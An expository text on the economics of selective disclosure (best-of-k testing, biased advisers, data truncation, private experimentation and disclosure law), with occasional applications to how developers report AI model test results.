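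Selection raises scores, but a buyer who knows k can allow for the average increase by raising the cutoff. Selection also changes the spread of scores, which a higher cutoff does not correct. If a single draw has a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten has a standard deviation of 0.59 when the draws are normal and 1.24 when they are exponential.

The difference comes from the upper tail. Very high draws are rare under a normal distribution, so the best of ten usually falls in a narrow range. An exponential distribution has a thicker tail, so the best draw may be far above the others or only a little above them.

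The likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion. With normal noise, a score of x is e^(x − 0.5) times as likely from a good product as from a bad one, so a score of 1 multiplies the odds that the product is good by 1.6, and a score of 3 multiplies them by 12. High scores are therefore strong evidence, and picking the best results tends to produce them. With exponential noise, every score above 1 multiplies the odds by the same 2.7. Scores below 1 are much more informative, because a good product can never get one, but a seller who picks the best of ten will rarely have to show one.

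The Gumbel distribution lies exactly between the two cases. Its cumulative distribution function, the chance that the noise is at most ε, is F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε)). The chance that all k draws are at most ε is F(ε)^k, and

F(ε)^k = exp(−k·exp(−ε)) = F(ε − log k)

so taking the best of k adds log k to the score and leaves the spread unchanged. A buyer who knows k simply subtracts log k.

For a single published score, Di Tillio and colleagues prove that the effect of a larger pool depends on the shape of log(−log F(ε)), which is a straight line for Gumbel noise. A larger pool always helps the receiver if the curve is concave, as with normal noise, and always hurts if it is convex, as with exponential noise. When the sender shows several scores, the corresponding results require a somewhat stronger condition, but a larger pool still helps with normal noise and hurts with exponential noise.

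Unlike a very large pool of grades, a very large pool of scores does not necessarily destroy information. With normal noise, the spread of the best score shrinks toward zero as the pool grows, so in the limit the score reveals quality exactly. With exponential noise, the share of good products rejected in the example levels off at 37%, the Gumbel figure. Di Tillio and colleagues show that the best score fully reveals quality in the limit only if the hazard rate of the noise, f(ε) / (1 − F(ε)), grows without bound. Here f is the density of the noise and F is its cumulative distribution function, and the hazard rate measures how quickly the tail falls off.

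For very large pools, the exponential case is fragile, because a tail only slightly thinner than exponential leads to full revelation, even if the two distributions would be hard to tell apart in data. A reader of a real test report would seldom know the tail well enough to say which result applies. The contrast between scores and grades is more useful in practice. If a developer reports only that a model passed its best test, a large pool makes the report worthless. The exact score on that test may still be informative, provided the test has no ceiling that a dangerous model could also reach.

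There is also reason to expect helpful selection to be more common than harmful selection. Suppose someone draws two scores and tosses a coin to decide whether to show the buyer the higher or the lower. If the buyer doesn't know how the coin landed, this is the same as seeing one random score. Learning how it landed can only help the buyer. So seeing the higher score and seeing the lower score cannot both be worse than seeing a random one. If the noise is symmetric, high and low are mirror images, and Di Tillio and colleagues conclude that neither kind of selection can be harmful in every decision problem.

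This conclusion covers a sender who picks the best of a known number of scores, but not one who repeats a test until a score clears a fixed bar and then publishes that score. When the noise is normally distributed, repeating the test this way hurts the receiver, and a higher bar hurts more. A bad product clears a high bar less often than a good one, but the receiver does not see the failed attempts.

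### When the receiver does not know the size of the pool

In the letter-grade example where the seller can report only one grade, suppose the buyer thinks the seller ran either 1 or 50 tests, with equal probability. After seeing an A, the buyer puts the probability that the product is good at 0.57. If the buyer knew the number of tests, that probability would be 0.82 for one test and 0.50 for fifty. The seller who picked the best of fifty grades therefore benefits at the expense of the seller who reported their only grade.

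The receiver's uncertainty about N does not necessarily change how the size of the pool affects informativeness. Farina and colleagues consider a random N that only the sender sees, and the main comparisons still hold in a simple version with two states, two possible results and room to disclose one.

For scores, Di Tillio and colleagues note that a receiver who is only slightly unsure of the pool size k loses almost nothing by acting as if k were known. Greater doubt tends to hurt, most clearly with Gumbel noise. A receiver who knows k can then subtract log k and do as well as with a random score, but one who is unsure of k doesn't know how much to subtract. How doubt affects receivers in general is still an open problem.

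A receiver who doesn't suspect selection does worse than one who understands it, but not always worse than with a random score. In the normal example, with a cutoff halfway between the two qualities and equal losses from both kinds of mistake, a buyer who sees a random score wrongly accepts 31% of bad products and wrongly rejects 31% of good ones. If the seller secretly shows the better of two scores, wrong acceptances rise to 52% and wrong rejections fall to 10%. These changes cancel out exactly. An unsuspecting buyer gains a little if their cutoff is slightly higher and they would reject the product without a test.

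This accidental benefit disappears as the pool grows. If the seller shows the best of ten results without saying so, the same buyer accepts 97% of bad products. With a very large pool, the buyer accepts every product, which is no better than deciding without any test. The gain from selection with normally distributed noise therefore depends on the receiver knowing roughly how much selection there was.

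### Choosing which aspect to show

The results so far all measured the same thing, so the seller could rank them from best to worst. In *Selected Facts*, Antić and Chakraborty (2024) study a sender who learns several different facts about a proposal and must reveal exactly k of them. The sender commits to a policy for choosing which facts to reveal before learning them, and the receiver knows the policy. After seeing the k facts, the receiver accepts or rejects the proposal.

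In one of their examples, a bill would help or hurt each of three citizens. A politician always wants it to pass but can prove its effect on only one citizen. A voter wants it to pass only if it helps a majority. The bill helps all three with probability 1/6, hurts all three with probability 1/6, and has each of the six mixed outcomes with probability 1/9. If it passes, the voter gains 1 if it helps two citizens and 2 if it helps all three, and loses 1 if it hurts two and 2 if it hurts all three.

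The politician's obvious policy is to show the voter a citizen whom the bill helps whenever there is one. The voter then passes the bill unless it hurts everyone. In that case the politician has to show a citizen whom it hurts, and the voter can infer that it hurts all the others too.

The politician can do better by sometimes showing bad news. When the bill affects one citizen differently from the other two, the politician shows that citizen, whether the bill helps or hurts them. When it affects all three in the same way, the politician picks one at random. A voter who learns that the bill hurts citizen 1 has two possibilities to consider. The chance that it hurts only citizen 1 is 1/9, and the chance that it hurts everyone and the politician picked citizen 1 is 1/18. The loss in the second case is twice the gain in the first, so the voter breaks even and is willing to pass the bill. The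 calculation for a citizen whom the bill helps is the same with the roles reversed. The politician therefore gets the bill passed every time and has no reason to abandon the policy after learning the facts.

This works because bad news about one citizen usually comes from a bill that helps the majority, so the receiver approves after seeing it, even when the bill hurts everyone. More generally, whenever the sender wants approval and the receiver would refuse it, the sender needs another case in which both would approve and which shares the facts the sender discloses. Antić and Chakraborty show that the sender can always get its way if and only if there are enough such cases, weighted by their likelihood and by what is at stake for the receiver. The policy would fail if the politician had to reveal the bill's effect on two citizens. When a bill hurts everyone, the politician would have to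 reveal two injured citizens, and no bill that helps a majority injures two.

In problems with this structure, the receiver does best by naming the k aspects in advance. A voter who always asks about citizen 1, and passes the bill only if it helps that citizen, gains 4/9 on average, compared with zero under the politician's policy and 2/3 with full information. The voter only has to take away the politician's choice of topic, without predicting the politician's arguments. When the available facts vary from case to case in less regular ways, the receiver may do better by leaving the sender some choice.

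### Evidence passed down a chain

Evidence often passes through several people before it reaches the person who acts on it. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a chain in which each person is first a receiver and then a sender. In one example, managers at a company tell new workers stories about whether hard work is rewarded. Workers later become managers and can pass on the stories they heard, along with one of their own. Managers can leave stories out but cannot invent them, and they want the next generation to work hard whether or not hard work is rewarded.

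The chain has no space limit, so K is irrelevant. The problem for new workers is that they don't know how many stories existed. With probability δ, a manager's stories reach the next worker. Otherwise, the worker hears nothing and the collection starts again. Workers hear how many stories there are of each kind, but not their order or when the chain last broke.

Each favorable story now carries some bad news, because managers may have suppressed a run of stories between any two that they pass on. A worker who hears one more favorable story therefore infers one more run of suppressed stories. When stories rarely get lost, the chain goes back further and these runs are longer on average. They are also longer if hard work is not rewarded, so inferring another run lowers the worker's estimate.

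The grades from earlier show how this works, with "good" now meaning that hard work pays. Suppose managers pass on all A's and B's and suppress the rest. An A or a B turns up 70% of the time if hard work pays and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Passing on one more B multiplies the worker's odds by

1.25 × (1 − 0.7δ) / (1 − 0.3δ)

The 1.25 is the likelihood ratio of the B itself, and the fraction is the effect of one more hidden run. Their product is at least 1 only if δ is 0.43 or less. At δ = 0.9 it is 0.63, so each B does more harm than good and managers would rather drop it.

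If managers pass on only A's, each A multiplies the odds by 1.7 when δ is 0.9 and by 1.08 when δ is 0.99, rather than by its face value of 4.5.

Antić and Pei prove that when δ is close enough to 1, people pass on only the most favorable kind of result, though they may pass on many results of that kind. The proof has to exclude some equilibria, such as those in which people pass on only B's. It is enough to assume either that replacing a worse result with a better one always raises the receiver's estimate, or that people who disclose one kind of result also disclose every better kind they hold. The theorem still holds if there is a limit on how many results each person can pass on.

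In Dye's one-result model, a sender who is more likely to hold evidence discloses more of it. The opposite happens in the chain, because a manager who tells one more story reminds workers of the stories left untold. Dye's sender can hold only one result, so disclosing it proves that the sender is hiding nothing.

The effect also occurs without many generations, when a single sender has an unknown number of results, with a probability δ of one more after each. If this sender discloses every result above a fixed standard, the condition for including B's is the same as in the chain of generations, and B's are left out when δ exceeds 0.43. Some other strategies work only with a single sender. For example, a single sender may disclose an occasional second-best result even when δ is high, in an equilibrium that would not hold in the chain.

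Workers can learn more even as managers become more selective. Among equilibria with a fixed standard, Antić and Pei take the one with the most disclosure at each δ and measure how much workers learn from the stories they hear. This amount rises steadily with δ, without dropping at the points where managers stop passing on another kind of story. At each of these points, hearing one more story of that kind leaves the worker's odds unchanged, so workers lose nothing when managers stop passing those stories on.

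## Why a selective report may include bad results

Most of the senders described so far leave out bad results whenever they can, but real senders often include some. Dziuda (2006), in *Strategic Argumentation*, mentions an advertisement for the database program dBase IV in which the company admitted that the program cost more than its competitors and handled errors less well. The company could still have been hiding worse flaws.

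### Copying an honest expert

In *Strategic argumentation*, Dziuda (2011) shows that biased experts include arguments against their own side in every equilibrium, and that these arguments do not influence the person they advise.

The expert might be a financial adviser who knows arguments for and against an investment. The arguments are verifiable, but the client does not know how many exist. The adviser may be honest and disclose every argument, or biased and want the client to invest regardless. The client cares about the share of all arguments, disclosed or not, that favor investing.

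Hiding every unfavorable argument cannot be an equilibrium for biased advisers. If they all did so, a client who saw even one unfavorable argument would conclude that the adviser was honest, since honest advisers nearly always have some, and would take the report at face value. Given a report of 100 favorable arguments and one unfavorable, the client would believe that 99% of the arguments favored investing. Biased advisers would therefore start including one unfavorable argument.

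The client's estimate also cannot rise with the first few admissions. If it did, every adviser with bad results would admit some, and only advisers with no bad results would admit nothing. The client should then give those advisers the highest estimate, which contradicts the assumption that admissions raise it. The estimate must therefore be the same for a report with no admissions and for one with a few. It stays the same up to some maximum number of admissions, which biased advisers never exceed.

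To see where the ceiling lies, take advisers with 100 favorable arguments, and let the number of unfavorable ones be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Let π be the share of advisers who are biased, and let the ceiling be 100x. At the ceiling, the face value of the report must equal the average quality behind all reports with that many admissions or fewer:

1 / (1 + x) = [π·ln 2 + (1 − π)·ln(1 + x)] / [π + (1 − π)·x]

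The terms with π cover biased advisers. They all stay under the ceiling, and on average 69% (ln 2) of their arguments are favorable. The terms with 1 − π cover honest advisers who have few enough unfavorable arguments to fall under the ceiling. If half of all advisers are biased, the ceiling is 36 admissions and the client's estimate is 74%.

| Unfavorable arguments held | Shown by a biased adviser | True share favorable | Estimate if the adviser is honest | Estimate if the adviser is biased |
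|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 74% | 74% |
| 20 | 20 | 83% | 74% | 74% |
| 40 | 33 | 71% | 71% | 74% |
| 60 | 20 | 63% | 63% | 74% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 74% |

Biased advisers with fewer than 36 unfavorable arguments disclose them all. With 36 or more, they disclose fewer the worse the investment is. Other patterns of hiding would produce the same estimates, but Dziuda shows that only this kind remains if hiding anything lowers the adviser's payoff by a small fixed amount.

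The table also shows why the client ignores the admissions. A report with no admissions would be excellent news if it were complete, but there is a 53% chance that the adviser is hiding 100 unfavorable arguments. A report with 20 admissions would be less encouraging if it were complete, but the chance of hidden arguments is 46%, and the adviser would be hiding only about 40. The differences offset each other, and both reports work out at 74%. The client learns only from the number of favorable arguments, which both kinds of adviser disclose in full.

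This hurts honest advisers with a strong case. If an adviser has no unfavorable arguments, clients estimate 74% when the truth is 100%, and some turn down a good investment as a result.

If only 10% of advisers are biased, the ceiling falls to 20 admissions, because clients trust reports more and a biased adviser can be more one-sided. If 90% are biased, it rises to 43. As honest advisers become very rare, the ceiling approaches 44 and the estimate approaches 69%, the average for everyone with 100 favorable arguments. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, writes that the admissions vanish along with the honest experts, but in Dziuda's result the ceiling rises. With no honest advisers left to copy, admissions would be unnecessary, because biased advisers could all stop making them and still get 69%.

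Clients may also not know which fund pays the adviser's commission, and therefore which fund the adviser favors. A long list of arguments for one fund reveals the adviser's bias, since an adviser biased toward the other fund would not have disclosed so many. Clients can then discount the report as before. A report with only a few arguments on either side might come from any kind of adviser, so clients ignore it completely.

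Marketing research usually finds that two-sided messages are more persuasive than one-sided ones, but in this model they are equally persuasive. Dziuda suggests that the difference may come from readers who take reports at face value. These readers reward one-sided reports, which attracts biased experts to one-sided reporting and gives more careful readers reason to find two-sided reports more credible.

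### Making a bad dataset look like a good one

Gao's model has no honest senders, yet the reports still include bad results. The sender has a large dataset, and the receiver does not know how large it is.

Suppose a good system passes 80% of trials and a bad one passes 50%. A developer runs 200 trials of a bad system and gets 100 passes and 100 failures. If the developer omits 75 of the failures, the published data show 100 passes in 125 trials, or 80%. They look the same as the complete results of 125 trials of a good system.

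The trick costs data. A bad system produces passes only 0.5/0.8 as often as a good one, so its developer needs 1.6 times as many trials to produce the same report. In general, Gao measures how hard it is to pass off state j as a better state k by

r = max over outcomes d of f_k(d) / f_j(d)

where f_k(d) and f_j(d) are the frequencies of outcome d in the two states. Here the ratio is 1.6 for passes and 0.4 for failures, so r is 1.6. Developers of bad systems have more than enough failures, and it is the passes they run short of.

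Now suppose that developers run either 125 or 200 trials, that half of all systems are good, and that the two are unrelated.

| System | Trials run | What the developer publishes | Reader's probability that the system is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 200 | 160 passes, 40 failures | 100% |
| Good | 125 | 100 passes, 25 failures | 50% |
| Bad | 200 | 100 passes, 25 failures | 50% |
| Bad | 125 | All results, about half of them passes | 0% |

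The developer with a bad system and 200 trials gains at the expense of the one with a good system and 125. The second developer has already published all its results and can do nothing more to prove that its system is good. A developer with a bad system and 125 trials could also trim its data to an 80% pass rate, but that would leave only about 78 trials, and the reader knows that no developer with a good system ran so few.

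Gao finds the same division when the size of the dataset can vary continuously. Senders with a bad state and plenty of data gain by dropping observations. Senders with a good state or little data disclose everything and still face suspicion. If there is also a medium state, senders with that state fall into up to three groups. Those with a lot of data pass their state off as good, those with very little are suspected of having a bad state, and some in between may disclose everything and be believed.

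If the reader knows that the developer ran 200 trials, the trick fails, because the unraveling argument applies to the 75 missing ones. It also fails if the reader knows only that the number of trials was between 125 and 199, because a bad system cannot then produce the 100 passes that even the smallest dataset from a good system would contain. Gao proves more generally that the sender's advantage disappears as the receiver's uncertainty about the size of the dataset shrinks to zero.

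### When a failure helps the sender

In the example with two qualities, the 25 published failures don't help the developer of the bad system. Gao notes that sanitization, here publishing 100 passes and no failures, would lead to the same estimate. With more possible qualities, a sender may need to publish some bad results for the imitation to work.

Gao's example is an algorithm that predicts whether it will rain. It may be of high, medium or low quality.

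| Outcome | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicts no rain | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Correctly predicts rain | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Predicts rain, stays dry | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Predicts no rain, it rains | 10% | 5% | 10% |

A sender with a low-quality algorithm and 150 forecasts can imitate a sender with a high-quality one and 100 forecasts. To do so, the sender has to report ten failures, which are days when the algorithm predicted no rain and it rained. Such failures are rare for a medium-quality algorithm, which would need 200 forecasts to produce ten. If the sender reported only five, a medium-quality algorithm with only 150 forecasts could produce the same report. The reader would then suspect medium quality as well as low, and would lower their estimate.

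Medium-quality algorithms make this mistake so rarely that they are harder to pass off as high-quality than low-quality algorithms are. If each has 300 forecasts, a report on the low-quality algorithm can include 200 of them and still look like a report on a high-quality one, but a report on the medium-quality algorithm can include only 150. Readers trust larger reports more, so if no algorithm could have more than 300 forecasts, they rate the low-quality algorithm higher.

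### Why senders with nothing to gain tell the whole truth

These results depend on a choice among equilibria. Gao uses *truth-leaning equilibrium*, a concept from Hart, Kremer and Perry's *Evidence Games* (2016), which adds two small assumptions. A sender who would do equally well by revealing all or part of its evidence reveals all of it, and there is always a tiny chance that a sender reveals everything regardless of the consequences. These assumptions are why the developer with a good system and 125 trials publishes its 25 failures, which gives the developer with a bad system a report to copy.

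In an example from Hart and colleagues, a professor negotiating a salary may hold news that a journal accepted one paper, news that a journal rejected another, both, or neither. In one equilibrium, professors show nothing because the dean would take an acceptance as a sign of a hidden rejection. Truth-leaning rules this out because, if nobody normally shows an acceptance, the rare professor who does is telling the whole truth and has no rejection to hide, so the dean should pay accordingly. In the truth-leaning equilibrium, professors with an acceptance show it and leave out any rejection.

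Hart and colleagues prove that, in games of this kind, no equilibrium is better for the receiver than a truth-leaning one. The receiver could not do better even by announcing in advance how it would reward each report. Gieczewski and Titova (2026) show in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* that a truth-leaning equilibrium in these games also survives if groups of senders can jointly announce a new way of reporting and the receiver correctly works out who would join.

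Picking the receiver's best equilibrium is harder to defend in other games. Gieczewski and Titova describe an incumbent who wants only to be reelected and knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the voter better. The incumbent is best off saying nothing in either case. In the voter's best equilibrium, though, the voter treats silence as strong evidence for one particular challenger, for no good reason, and this forces the incumbent to reveal the truth.

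### Disclosing a result without its explanation

A report can also mislead when the sender discloses a genuine bad result and withholds what the reader needs to interpret it. Gao and Lu (2024), in *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure*, model an investor who finds that customers of a coffee chain are buying fewer items per order. This is bad news if regular customers are losing interest, but good news if the chain is attracting new customers who place small orders. The investor may or may not learn which explanation is correct.

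The investor can bet on the share price rising or falling before publishing anything, so we can no longer assume that the receiver knows which way the sender leans. This changes the result of Dye's one-result model. Silence leaves the price unchanged and earns the investor nothing, so the investor always publishes the receipts, even though the market did not know that anyone had them. The investor does not necessarily publish the explanation.

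Suppose the shares trade at $100. Given the receipts, they are equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $160 depending on the explanation, so the average is $80. Half of the investors who find the receipts also find the explanation, and no other source reveals it before they close their bets. If publishing the receipts alone moves the price by m dollars, an investor adds the explanation only if the full story would move it further. The investors who withhold it are therefore those who know that the shares are worth between 100 − m and 100 + m, or $100 on average. They make up m/80 of the investors who know the explanation. The market averages over them and the investors who never found it:

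[80 + 100·(m/80)] / [1 + m/80] = 100 − m

which gives m of about 17, so the price falls to $83.

An investor who learns that the shares are worth $110 could buy them, publish everything and make $10. But betting on a fall and publishing only the receipts would make $17. The price then drops even though the evidence as a whole is good news. The investor would publish the explanation if it were very good or very bad, so only moderate news stays hidden.

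Gao and Lu find that investors who are more likely to discover the explanation withhold it less often. If nine in ten investors found it, publishing the receipts alone would move the price by only about $10, because the market would suspect that most investors who did so were withholding the explanation.

A developer could do something similar by reporting a low score on a hacking test without mentioning that the model refused most of the tasks. The score is accurate, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do if it attempted them all. Unlike the investor, the developer usually wants to shift its readers' beliefs in one direction, so it would explain the score only when the explanation made it more reassuring.

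### What a reader can check

A reader cannot detect dropped failures by checking whether the published results look natural. In Gao's equilibrium, every published dataset has the same proportions as a complete one, so the reader needs some idea of how much data the sender should have. The number of passes is more useful than the pass rate. A report of 160 passes and 40 failures has the same pass rate as a report of 100 passes and 25 failures, but a developer with a bad system would need 320 trials to produce the larger report.

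More detailed results also help the receiver. Suppose half of a good system's passes come on hard tasks, so that hard passes make up 40% of its trials, compared with 10% for a bad system. If the developer must report hard and easy passes separately, it needs four times as many trials to make a bad system look good, up from 1.6 times. The developer with 200 trials of a bad system has only 20 hard passes, enough to imitate a good system with 50 trials. Gao shows that splitting outcomes into finer categories never hurts the receiver, and recommends that receivers insist on the most detailed version of an experiment when they can.

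Admitting unfavorable arguments can convince a reader that the adviser is honest, if there are enough of them. In the earlier example, only an honest adviser would report 100 favorable arguments and 60 unfavorable ones, since a biased adviser would have included no more than 36 unfavorable ones. But that report also makes the investment look mediocre. When the admissions leave the investment looking attractive, a biased adviser would make them too.

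A client who knows the subject is harder to mislead because they have a better idea of how many arguments to expect. Dziuda shows that the client does better as uncertainty about that number falls, and learns everything when there is no uncertainty left. A client may prefer an adviser who knows fewer arguments. If those arguments are still fairly representative, the client loses little accuracy and can better judge what is missing. Dziuda suggests that a newspaper with few reporters may have less room to slant the news than one with many, because its readers know roughly how much it could have found.

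Counting results would not expose the investor in the coffee chain, who may have published every receipt. Gao and Lu find that misleading reports are rarer when other sources are more likely to reveal the shares' true value, since the investor then risks losing the bet. Giving the company a right of reply may not help. If other investors expect the company to know the explanation, they take its silence as a bad sign and the price falls further, which makes it more profitable to publish the receipts without the explanation.

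## Choosing how many tests to run and when to stop

In the models so far, the sender started with a set of results and chose which to show. Often the sender also decides privately how many tests to run. A company can test a product, hide a failure and test again until it has enough passes to fill a brochure. A careful buyer therefore has to ask how much the seller of a bad product would have had to spend on testing to produce the same brochure.

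### What a list of passes costs

In a simplified example, the seller already knows whether the product is good. A good product passes each test 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. Each test costs 1, and the seller earns 50 if buyers are convinced. Buyers see only the passes the seller shows them.

| Passes buyers ask for | Average cost with a good product | Average cost with a bad product |
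|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 40 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 60 |

If buyers ask for four passes, even the seller of a bad product will spend 40 on average to earn 50. Every seller then produces four passes, so buyers can't use them to tell good products from bad. If buyers ask for six, the seller of a bad product would have to spend 60 on average to earn 50. Even after a lucky early pass, the remaining five would cost 50 on average, which is all the seller would earn. Only sellers of good products try for six, so six passes prove that the product is good, even though buyers know that the seller would have hidden any failures.

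In the letter-grade example, a top grade picked from fifty was almost worthless as evidence because every seller already held fifty grades. Here sellers pay for each attempt, and getting a pass costs a seller with a bad product nine times as much as a seller with a good one.

This protection depends on the accuracy of the test. If good products passed 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, buyers would have to ask for 21 passes to deter sellers of bad products, and sellers of good products would spend 35 of their 50 on testing.

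### A seller who learns from its own tests

Sellers often don't know in advance whether their product is good. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, study a sender who starts with the same even odds as the receiver and decides after each result whether to run another test. Let p be the accuracy of the test, c its cost and U the prize. Even a sender who was sure that the product was bad would keep going with n passes still to get if n were at most

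(1 − p) × U / c

which is 5 with the numbers above. If the receiver asks for five passes or fewer, no sender ever gives up, so the list carries no information.

If the receiver asks for six, a sender gives up if the first two tests both fail and otherwise continues until the list is complete. The first failure lowers the chance that the product is good from 50% to 10%, and another test is still worth its cost. The second lowers the chance to about 1%, and another test is no longer worth it. The next table applies the same reasoning to longer lists.

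| Passes the receiver asks for | Good products that get them | Bad products that get them | Chance that a product with a full list is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 99% | 19% | 84% |
| 7 | 99% | 4% | 96% |
| 8 | 99% | 1% | 99% |

A receiver who took six passes at face value would put the odds that the product is good at more than 500,000 to 1, but one who understands how senders behave puts them at about 5 to 1. The list of six passes is informative only because some senders gave up before completing it, and most of those senders had bad products.

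Felgenhauer and Schulte prove that requiring a longer list of passes always makes a sender who completes it more believable. Senders prefer the shortest list that will persuade. If the receiver requires too many passes, nobody will try. Fifty passes, for example, would cost the whole prize even if no test failed. With a very inaccurate test, there may be no suitable length, because senders would keep testing until they completed any list short enough to be worth starting.

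The same list is less convincing from a sender with more to gain. If the prize were 500 instead of 50, the receiver would need more than fifty passes. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that this is why a small environmental group can be more persuasive than a large firm with the same evidence.

No number of reported passes guarantees persuasion. In another equilibrium, the receiver assumes that every pass comes with a hidden failure, so senders don't test at all. A receiver who insists on seeing some failures does no better than one who only counts passes. Dziuda's biased advisers disclosed unfavorable arguments to look like honest ones, but here there are no honest senders to imitate.

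### Cheap tests

When tests become cheaper, the receiver has to ask for more passes. At a cost of 0.1 per test, the list must contain at least 51 passes, and at 0.01 it must contain at least 501. A sender with a good product can still meet either requirement at a total cost of about 6, but the longer list takes more effort to read.

Suppose the receiver will look at no more than six results. Six passes cost the seller of a bad product 60 times the price of a test, which is less than the prize of 50 once the price falls below about 0.83. In general, if K is the largest number of results that the sender can show, Felgenhauer and Schulte find that persuasion is impossible when

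c ≤ (1 − p) × U / K

If tests are free, a list of favorable results cannot persuade, however long it is, because the sender can always keep testing until it has enough of them. A developer that can rerun an automated test overnight for almost nothing is close to this position.

A cheaper test can be less persuasive even if it is more accurate. Suppose the prize is still 50, the sender can show only one result, and the old test is 80% accurate and costs 20. The sender will try it once, since the chance of a pass is one half. After a failure, the chance of passing a second test is 32%, which is worth only 16, so the sender stops. A pass therefore means an 80% chance that the product is good. A new test is 90% accurate and costs 1, so the sender repeats it until the product passes, and a pass gives no information about whether the product is good. Felgenhauer and Schulte use this result to explain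 why academic journals may resist new methods. They also suggest that a journal can restore the value of evidence by restricting which methods it accepts, which makes favorable results harder to find.

The alternative is to ask for more evidence. Felgenhauer and Schulte report that the average article in the journal *Econometrica* grew from about 19 pages in 1985 to 37 in 2009, and that the appendix's share of the article rose from 6% to 21%. This fits their theory, since computing became much cheaper over the same period, but articles may have grown for other reasons.

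Cheap testing does no harm if the sender earns the same reward for either answer. Suppose a journal will publish a convincing paper whether it finds that a drug works or that it doesn't. A researcher who needs two matching results stops testing once she has them. With a 90% accurate test, the published conclusion is right 97% of the time, however cheap the test is.

### Testing to prove that nothing is missing

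Private testing can also lead to too much research. Emeric Henry's 2009 paper, subtitled "the cost of proving your honesty", considers a sender who decides how much research to do before seeing any results. According to the summary in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023), Henry found that when nobody can see how much research the sender does, the sender may do extra to counter the suspicion that it is reporting selectively.

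An example with a single test shows how this happens. A product is initially equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers pay 100 times the probability that it is good, so the price starts at 50. The test is 90% accurate and costs 10. If buyers could see whether a seller had tested, no seller would test, because a pass would raise the price to 90 and a failure would lower it to 10. The average price would still be 50, which leaves the seller with 40 after paying for the test.

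Now suppose sellers can test in secret. If buyers still paid 50 to silent sellers, a seller could test, show a pass for 90 and hide a failure for 50. That averages 70, or 60 after paying for the test. Sellers therefore test, and buyers learn to treat silence as a failure and pay only 10. A seller who skips the test then also gets 10, so every seller tests and earns 40 on average instead of 50. Buyers correctly infer every result, but sellers pay for tests they would rather not run.

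Buyers in Henry's model learn everything because they can work out how much research a sender would have chosen. Felgenhauer and Schulte point out that this depends on the sender fixing the amount in advance. If the sender can decide after each result whether to run another test, the receiver can work out the sender's plan but not how many tests the sender ran.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

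Suppose a perfectly enforced law now requires the sellers in the one-test example to disclose any result they have. Buyers then know that a silent seller has not tested, so they pay that seller 50. Testing still brings 40 on average after costs, so nobody tests and buyers now learn nothing.

In 1985, Matthews and Postlewaite analyzed sellers who can run a free test that reveals quality completely. Without a duty to disclose results, sellers cannot credibly claim that they haven't tested, so they test and disclose everything. If disclosure is mandatory, they can decline to test without arousing suspicion.

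In the one-test example, the law does no harm, because the buyers would have bought the product anyway and the test only changed the price. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) calls such information "mere foreknowledge" and contrasts it with information that can raise the value of what is sold. He concludes that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Buyers may need the right to stay silent, because a company that had to tell a farmer about the oil under a field before buying the field would have little reason to look for oil.

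Shavell's conclusion about sellers assumes that they know no more than buyers before investigating. Owners usually know more about their property, and Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) show in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that when sellers start out knowing more, a duty to disclose no longer leads to the best outcome.

Information about product risks matters more than foreknowledge because people who learn of a danger can avoid the product. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that a duty to disclose such risks can leave society better or worse off. Suppose a firm can sell to 100 people, who value its product at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 100. The product costs nothing to make and is equally likely to be safe or to cause each buyer harm worth 80. The firm sets the most profitable price and pays no compensation for harm.

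| What buyers believe | Price | Buyers | Firm's profit | Total benefit to firm and buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 3,750 |
| Untested | 30 | 30 | 900 | 1,350 |
| Dangerous | 10 | 10 | 100 | 150 |

A test that reveals the risk costs 500. Under a duty to disclose, a firm that tests earns 1,300 on average, or 800 after paying for the test. It would earn 900 without testing, so it doesn't test, and the total benefit is 1,350. Without a duty, buyers treat silence as a sign of danger, so the firm tests. The total benefit averages 1,950, or 1,450 after the cost of the test, so society does better without the duty. But if the test cost 700, firms without a duty would still run it, and the total after that cost would be only 1,250. The duty would then be better because it would prevent a test that costs more than it adds to the total benefit.

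In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, firms' testing costs vary and buyers cannot observe them. Some silent firms haven't tested, so buyers give firms that hide bad results some benefit of the doubt, as in Dye's model. Voluntary disclosure can still be better overall if it brings out enough additional good news.

The conflict would disappear if the government could decide which tests firms must run, since it could then require disclosure without discouraging testing. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this well. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one.

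Enforcement involves a similar trade-off. In Dahm, González and Porteiro's *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (2018), a regulator may detect and fine a firm that hides what it knows about its product. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also leads the firm to look for less information. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (2025) similarly finds that fines alone are generally not enough, partly because they discourage firms from investigating possible harm before launch.

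Under strict liability, a firm must compensate customers injured by its product, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell note that fully compensated customers don't need to know the risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. The firm can still use the information to set a price that covers the expected harm. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing, so customers bear the losses and disclosure matters again.

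Liability doesn't always lead to the right amount of testing. Friehe and Schulte, in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, combine liability with a regulator who must approve the product. A firm may test too little if it is not fully liable, and may test too much even if it is. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, considers harm that even the seller can't discover until some customers have suffered it. A strictly liable seller has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or fix a harmful product before the public finds out, but it also has a reason to test too little, because a whistleblower might leak a bad result.

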